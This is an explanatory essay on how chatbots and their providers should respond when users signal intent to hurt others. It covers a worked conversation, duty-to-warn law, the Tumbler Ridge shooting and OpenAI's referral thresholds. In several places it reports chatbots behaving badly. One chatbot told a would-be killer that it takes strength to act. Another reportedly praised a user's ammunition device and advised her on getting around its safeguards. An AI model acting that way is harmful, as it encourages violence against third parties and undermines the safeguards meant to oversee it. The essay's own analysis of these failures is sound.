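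When a user declares a plan to hurt someone, the model should calmly refuse to help, oppose the act and suggest a particular person to call. Ending the chat makes most sense when the user keeps trying to get help with an attack and ignores everything else the model says, because the conversation is then doing him no good.

### A conversation in six messages

Suppose the man with the grudge works up to his plan over six messages instead of announcing it at once.

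A user begins by writing that his former business partner cheated him out of his savings. A poor reply calls the partner a thief who deserves whatever he gets. That accepts one side of a dispute and starts to present the partner as deserving punishment. A better reply is just as kind to the user but doesn't assume the partner is guilty. It says that losing the money must be frightening, and asks what happened and what records he has.

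The man answers that a lawyer wanted more money than he has left, and that nobody will do anything. If the model agreed that the system is rigged and he is on his own, it would strengthen the last-resort thinking that worries threat assessors. It could instead acknowledge that the cost is a real obstacle, then suggest free legal advice and a fraud report to the police. It could also ask who has been helping him through this, and in this example he mentions a sister.

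Then he writes that he lies awake picturing his partner begging for his life. Many people have such thoughts after a betrayal, so a lecture or an instant hotline number would be clumsy. Adding details to the scene would be worse, because the model would be rehearsing the killing with him. The model should instead tell him that such thoughts are common and ask whether he has considered acting on them, because his answer matters more than the fantasy.

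He ignores the question and asks for the partner's new address, so they can talk face to face. On its own this would be an ordinary request, and a model that looks only at the latest message will probably search for the address. Given what he wrote a moment earlier, the model should decline and tell him why. It can offer to draft a letter for a lawyer or mediator to send, so he can pursue the money without going near the house.

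The man now says it was all for a short story and asks the model to continue from the moment the hero finds the address. Accepting this explanation and carrying on would be a poor reply. Accusing him of lying would also be a mistake, because he might be embarrassed and looking for a way to back down. The model can say that the story sounds very close to what he just told it about his own savings, so it won't write that scene. It can then ask again whether he is thinking of hurting his partner.

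Finally, the user writes that he has thought it over and is going to the house on Friday to kill his partner. The original chatbot replied that it takes strength to stop waiting for other people. A bare refusal would avoid encouraging him but leave him alone with the plan. The model should instead reply briefly, asking him not to go and saying that nothing his partner did makes killing him right. It should urge him to call his sister now and stay with her on Friday, and to keep well away from the house and any weapon. It should also tell him to call the emergency number if he thinks he might act before Friday. The model should not promise to keep his plan secret, since the provider may have to alert someone.

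The better replies to the first two messages would also have been good replies to a man who never meant any harm. The model could have asked about his records and his family without suspecting him, and by the sixth message it had enough information to suggest someone he could turn to.

### A novelist and an angry employee

A thriller writer might ask for a scene in which a man decides to murder his former business partner. The model should write it, including the character's rage and the excuses he makes to himself. It can leave out any detail that would help a real killer, since readers rarely miss it. It should become more careful if the writer gives the victim the name and street of someone the writer knows, asks whether the method would really work, or loses interest in everything except the attack.

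Fictional elements in a conversation don't prove that a plan is imaginary. Chail identified with a *Star Wars* villain he had invented, and he also had a loaded crossbow. Google's claim that Gavalas was in a long fantasy role-play raises the same problem, because a user can enjoy a story and also believe it. When the model can't tell whether a plan is real, it can step out of the story for one message and ask, which a novelist could answer in a few seconds.

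An employee might write that she could happily push her boss down the stairs. Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets found in 1993 that most of the American students they surveyed had fantasized at least once about killing someone. If the employee goes on to complain about her boss's emails and talk about her weekend plans, the model should sympathize about the boss without questioning the remark. Giving her a crisis number would be insulting, and she might hide a more serious thought next time. The model should ask about the remark if she returns to it every night or begins to mention when he is alone.

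### Stigma, venting and thin evidence

Rules about delusions can make a model treat every mentally ill user as a threat. That would be unfair, since most people with serious mental illness are never violent. The sociologist Jeffrey Swanson estimates that curing all serious mental illness would reduce violence in the United States by only about 4%. A diagnosis alone should therefore change the model's response very little. If a woman mentions her schizophrenia while asking for a recipe, the model should give her the recipe. It should respond to a combination of warning signs, such as a user's belief that a particular person is out to get them, growing anger at that person and talk of stopping that person.

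OpenAI's new power to end chats is riskier in this respect. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love. The thoughts horrify them and do not make them dangerous, but they may write about them repeatedly, which could easily look like a fixation on violence. Pausing their accounts would seem to confirm their fear that they are dangerous. OpenAI's announcement does not define the warning signs it will use, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), so it is unclear how ChatGPT will distinguish them from people planning an attack.

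Another objection, that angry people need to vent, has less evidence behind it than most people assume. In a 2002 experiment by Brad Bushman, about 600 students received insulting comments on an essay. Those who then hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had insulted them were angrier afterward than those who sat quietly. Sophie Kjærvik and Bushman (2024) combined 154 studies and found that activities that calm the body reduced anger, while those that excite it generally did not.

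Talking to a chatbot is not the same as hitting a bag, and writing about upsetting experiences seems to bring a small benefit on average. The difference may be whether people are making sense of what happened or rehearsing their revenge. The objection is therefore a good reason not to shut down angry conversations, but it doesn't justify joining in. A model can let the man describe how the partner cheated him for as long as he likes and still decline to imagine the punishment with him.

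The most difficult objection is that a model has only text, and may judge someone dangerous because of a bad joke. Even professionals with full records are often wrong. Seena Fazel and colleagues (2012) reviewed risk assessment tools in 73 samples of mostly psychiatric patients and prisoners. Of the people the tools rated at moderate or high risk of violence, 41% later committed a violent offense. That share would be far lower among ordinary chatbot users, because so few of them attack anyone.

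How much evidence of danger a model needs depends on how it plans to respond. Let *p* be the chance that the user is dangerous, *B* the benefit of a response if he is, and *H* its harm if he is not. The response is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). Suppose a gentle question has a benefit of 1,000 if the user is dangerous and does 1 unit of harm if he is not. Then the model should ask whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.1%. If ending the chat has a benefit of only 100, because the user can go elsewhere, and does 50 units of harm, the chance has to be above about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they show why weak evidence can justify asking a question even when it doesn't justify ending the chat.

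Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans a middle course of this kind, in which ChatGPT becomes more cautious with information that someone could misuse if recent chats contain warning signs. That seems sensible, provided the caution fades when nothing further happens. OpenAI is also adding rules that don't depend on judging individual users. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. It will also withhold practical weapons information from teenagers "even when a question appears harmless", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These limits slightly inconvenience historians, journalists and curious teenagers because of a few people whom the model cannot identify.

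## When should a provider alert the police or someone else?

If a user writes that he will kill his former business partner on Friday, the chatbot can discourage him, but only the provider can get a warning to the partner. The provider would do this by escalating the conversation, which means passing it to human reviewers, a trusted contact, emergency services or the police. No American court appears to have decided whether a chatbot provider must escalate such threats. The best-known precedent concerns a psychologist in California.

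### *Tarasoff v. Regents*

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. The psychologist's superior then told the staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

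Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist's special relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect other people from him. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else, so the rule's usual name, the "duty to warn", is a little too narrow.

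Therapists had objected that they couldn't reliably predict violence and that patients would stop confiding in them. The majority replied that it expected only ordinary professional skill, and that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice William Clark dissented because he thought the rule would cause more violence, as dangerous people would avoid treatment or withhold information during it.

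The campus police had heard about the threat and questioned Poddar, but the court rejected the claim against them because they had no special relationship with either him or Tarasoff.

California soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who said he would kill a child in his neighborhood but did not say which one. Within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The state's Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighborhood, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. In 1985 the legislature restricted therapists' liability to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. The Texas Supreme Court refused to adopt the duty in 1999, while the Washington Supreme Court extended it in 2016 to foreseeable victims whom the patient had not threatened.

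The man with the grudge would be an easy case for a therapist in California, since he has identified his victim. A patient who talks about shooting strangers would be a much harder case, although a warning about him might save more lives.

### Therapist, platform or bystander

People confide in chatbots much as they do in therapists, and a provider may have a fuller record of what a user said than any therapist's notes. But a therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, examines him, and can often start the process of committing him to a hospital. A provider has usually never met the user and may not know his real name. The special relationship in *Tarasoff* came from treatment, and a court would have to extend it considerably to cover everyone with a chatbot account.

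A chatbot provider seems closer to a social media platform. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court compared platforms to phone companies, which are not accomplices to the crimes their customers discuss. But phone companies don't listen to calls, while some chatbot providers scan conversations for violence and employ people to read the ones that look dangerous. Under American law, someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly if that increases the danger or if people were relying on it. Victims' families will find either condition hard to meet. A provider that reads a threat and does nothing has probably not made an attack more likely than if it had never looked, and most victims did not know that anyone was looking. The rule could also discourage providers from reading flagged chats, since doing so would expose them to liability.

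The bystander comparison works only if the model did not add to the danger. If the chatbot told the man that it takes strength to stop waiting for others, his partner's family could rely on the ordinary duty not to create danger and would not need *Tarasoff*.

The choice between these comparisons therefore matters most when the model behaved well and the company alerted no one. Such a provider resembles the campus police, who knew about Poddar's threat and escaped liability. A plaintiff's lawyer might doubt that this comparison will settle the question, because a provider can be the only party that knows of a threat. A court could go beyond *Tarasoff*, as *Tarasoff* went beyond earlier law, and create a narrow duty for cases where a trained reviewer has concluded that a user probably means to kill someone.

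### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to tell the Canadian police. They decided against it, and the company closed the account.

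A spokeswoman later said that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was the company's test for calling the police. The Next Web (2026) reports that the employees who read the messages thought they showed an imminent risk. If so, the company and these employees agreed on the test but disagreed about whether this user met it.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the police released her name. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, WTOP reports.

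In April, Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" about the account. British Columbia's Apology Act stops plaintiffs from using an apology to prove fault. American federal courts have no equivalent rule, so his letter could help the families more in California than in British Columbia.

### The suits and the question of who decided

Seven families sued in April, and thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. They accuse OpenAI and Altman of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The September plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles the company's public relations, overruled the safety team's recommendation to call the RCMP.

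Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. At least one complaint makes the allegation "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet prove it from direct knowledge. Whether it is true matters a good deal for culpability, because investigators who misjudged the messages made a mistake, perhaps a negligent one, while an executive who overruled them to avoid bad publicity would have knowingly put the company's image ahead of other people's safety.

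British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. The province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and the town's recovery, and has asked the court to make the company change how it detects and handles threats (TechSpot, 2026, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

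A call to the police was much less certain to prevent the shooting than the province suggests. Local police had already been to Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI can argue that one more report would have changed nothing. The plaintiffs can answer that days of messages about gun violence were a different kind of evidence and might have persuaded the police to keep guns out of the house. The police files should show what officers knew in June 2025 and when the guns were returned.

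### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. The company said that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report. Money may also influence both sides, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

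OpenAI also tried to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal, noting that the press had already published many of the conversations. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues".

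The order required the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and briefs publicly on December 8, with guidance on weapons and the names of third parties blacked out. The complete logs remain sealed while the parties negotiate over them.

Until those papers are public, the best evidence of what ChatGPT wrote comes from *Mother Jones*, which relied partly on unnamed sources. The magazine reported that the chatbot called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and advised her on getting around its safeguards.

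On December 7, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to tell the police. It denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused the user's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said that she complained about more cautious updates and said she would switch to another company's model, after which her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%.

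These figures help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, although 1,800 refusals are hard to interpret without the number of requests it granted. They help less on the duty to warn, because each refusal was a chance for OpenAI to notice her. Some of the refusals may have had nothing to do with violence, and OpenAI's published figures do not show how many came from each of her two accounts. But if many came from the second account, a jury will want to know why they did not lead anyone to look at it.

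The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet.

### How an escalation system works

Suppose the provider has a system for catching threats, and the man with the grudge has just sent the message about Friday.

Software screens the user's message first. OpenAI uses several kinds, including programs that sort text into categories and reasoning models that assess it. Good software also takes his earlier messages into account, because his request for the partner's address looks harmless without them.

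A trained reviewer then reads the flagged message with the surrounding conversation and either dismisses it, closes the account or passes it on for deeper investigation. A review delayed over a weekend may come too late to prevent violence. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

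Next, an investigator compares the case with the company's threshold for alerting someone outside the company. At OpenAI, mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The investigator needs the authority to decide whether to alert someone, or quick access to a person who has it. If investigators can only recommend, the company should at least require whoever overrules them to give written reasons.

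The provider also has to choose whom to alert. In the case of the man who thinks his partner is poisoning his water, the police can reach the partner, whom the provider may have no way to contact. For other users, a relative may be better. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, and in April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. But *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found the parental alerts did not reach parents, and *OpenAI Develops ChatGPT Feature to Alert Trusted Contacts During Mental Health Crises* (OECD, 2026) notes that a false alert could cause distress and violate the user's privacy. A trusted contact can also be the wrong person to alert, since the man might have named his partner years ago.

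Whatever the company decides, it should record the messages, the decision, who made it and why. Such a record would do much to settle whether Lehane's team had any part in the Tumbler Ridge decision. It also lets the company review old cases when its rules change.

Finally, the provider has to watch for users who return after it closes their accounts. Closing an account punishes the user but doesn't alert anyone to the danger, and if he opens another, the new reviewers may not know his history. When a provider closes an account for threats of violence, it should therefore search for new accounts by the same person and send any it finds straight to someone who has read the old file.

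### How OpenAI changed its threshold

Under OpenAI's published policy in 2025, reviewers could alert the police to an imminent threat to others, while ChatGPT pointed suicidal users to professional help, as Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains.

Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. A case could now qualify even if the user had not discussed "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. The company said that under the new rules it would have reported the account it closed in June. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of returning users.

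The letter leaves the timing unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which could be before the shooting. Global News asked when the changes took effect, after the company had left similar questions unanswered. If the changes came before February 10, OpenAI already had the shooter's messages and a rule under which it would have reported her. It would only have had to apply the new rule to old cases. Solomon seems to have seen this gap, because in March he asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

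OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria led to more referrals. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI did not break the figure down by place or outcome. The company plans to publish its first safety report, with more data, in early 2027.

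At least one referral led to a conviction. In March 2026, a 25-year-old Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a South Korean news report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. He had told ChatGPT he had bought guns, but his lawyer said he owned none. As with nearly every timely warning, nobody can know whether he would have attacked her.

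### What other providers do

Anthropic also reports some users. It filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, five of them about threats made in conversations with Claude, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). It filed reports even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, found no published threshold for Anthropic's referrals.

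A company has understandable reasons to report threats against its own people quickly, since it knows who and where they are and owes them a duty as their employer. But a stranger whom a user threatens to kill is in just as much danger, and is less likely to know about it. A provider that reports doubtful threats against its executives will have trouble explaining why it requires threats against anyone else to be credible and imminent.

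### What the law requires

The new chatbot laws mostly concern suicide or very large disasters.

| Place | Rule | Does it require a warning about a user who plans to attack someone? |
|---|---|---|
| California | A 2025 law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users and refer them to crisis services | No |
| California | A 2025 law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model contributing to a catastrophe | Not for an ordinary attack |
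| New York | A law in force since November 2025 requires AI companions to detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help | No |
| New York | The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | Not for an ordinary attack |
| Canada | Federal privacy law allows disclosure without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security | No, it only permits one |
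| European Union | The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Yes, if a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is disputed |

China has considered a duty to alert someone other than the police. Draft rules from December 2025 would have required a human to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact when a user of a humanlike chatbot spoke of suicide.

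Canadian ministers threatened to go further after Tumbler Ridge. Justice Minister Sean Fraser said the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not make them quickly, and The Logic reports that ministers planned to use two bills, one on privacy and one on online harms. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged them to include chatbots in the online harms bill. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also favors mandatory reporting. He told Bond that only people who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems.

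One model for mandatory reporting is the American law that requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. At its third-quarter rate, the company would make about 400 violence referrals in six months. Part of the difference comes from the legal duty, but the tasks also differ. Software can match an image against a list of known ones, and possessing the image is already a crime, whereas assessing a threat requires someone to predict what a person will do.

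### The false-alarm arithmetic

That prediction is hard mainly because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose a provider has a billion users, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning one. Suppose also that its software catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which is far more accurate than a real system is likely to be.

The software flags 990 people who are planning violence and about a million who are not. If the company reported every flag to the police, only about one report in 1,000 would be right.

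Human reviewers can make reports to the police far more accurate. Suppose they pass on 90% of the true flags and 0.1% of the false ones. The police then receive about 890 true reports and 1,000 false ones, so nearly half are right. The system still misses about 110 planners, mostly because reviewers dismiss true flags, as OpenAI's leaders did in June 2025.

The result depends heavily on how often reviewers are wrong about harmless people.

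| False flags that reviewers pass on | True reports | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 890 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 1% | 890 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 5% | 890 | 50,000 | 2% |

Reviewers who see only text would find it hard to pass on only one false flag in 1,000. The workload is also heavy, and tired reviewers make more mistakes. At ten minutes a flag, a million flags would keep about 83 reviewers busy for a year. A million false flags every month would require about 1,000 reviewers.

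Reporting may still be worthwhile despite these figures. Suppose a police visit stops one planned attack in ten, and one wrongly reported person in 1,000 suffers serious harm from the visit. In the first row, the reports would prevent 89 attacks and seriously harm one innocent person. In the last row, they would prevent just as many attacks but seriously harm 50 innocent people and frighten tens of thousands. The case for reporting gets much weaker as review gets worse, so a law that requires more reports should also require enough trained people to review the flags.

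### Privacy, police visits and silence

OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. Both concerns are serious. About one in five people whom American police shoot dead has a known mental illness, and users who frighten a reviewer will often be unwell. Human reviewers don't always catch mistakes. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father who had photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and a human reviewer did not stop the report. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

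Privacy law was probably not the main obstacle to calling the police about Van Rootselaar. Canadian law permits disclosure in an emergency, and Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the US Stored Communications Act, which limits when companies can disclose users' messages, applies to ChatGPT. It is harder to decide how much monitoring of their conversations users should accept. To find 1,000 people planning violence among a billion, the hypothetical provider has to scan everyone's messages and let strangers read the private conversations of a million harmless users. It can limit the harm by letting reviewers see only what they need, deleting files on people it has cleared, and telling users plainly that it scans their messages and that reviewers may read them.

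Telling users about reporting may lead some to keep quiet, as Clark predicted of patients in *Tarasoff*. If a fifth of the 1,000 planners stopped mentioning their plans, true reports would fall from about 890 to 710, and the model would lose its chance to talk those 200 people out of violence. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws had raised homicide rates in American states by about 5%. That seems too large an increase for patients' silence alone to explain, since serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence. But the estimate is still a reason not to assume that more reporting always saves lives.

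A user's silence matters more if the chatbot is good at calming people down, and probably less if it already agrees with its users, because confiding in an agreeable chatbot may leave someone worse off than telling nobody.

### Where to set the threshold

The biggest flaw in OpenAI's old test was the word "imminent". Requiring an imminent threat makes sense for an emergency call, and it protects people who are only venting. But the shooting came eight months after OpenAI closed the account, so a reviewer could have correctly decided that no attack was imminent and still missed a future killer. Police and threat assessors can also do more if they have eight months to act instead of an hour.

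A better threshold would be whether a trained reviewer who has read the whole conversation thinks the user seriously intends to kill or badly injure someone. A named victim or a date would strengthen the case but would not be essential. When the reviewer is unsure, the company could first consult an outside threat assessor without identifying the user, or alert a trusted contact if the user has chosen one. It should call the police when waiting would be more dangerous than a police visit.

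The man with the grudge meets this test easily. The provider should call the police where his partner lives the day he sends the message, give them his words and not just a summary, and ask them to warn the partner. The man who believes his water is poisoned has not threatened anyone, so a relative or a mental health crisis team is a better first choice, unless he starts to talk about stopping his partner. The provider doesn't need to alert anyone about the employee who joked that she could push her boss down the stairs.
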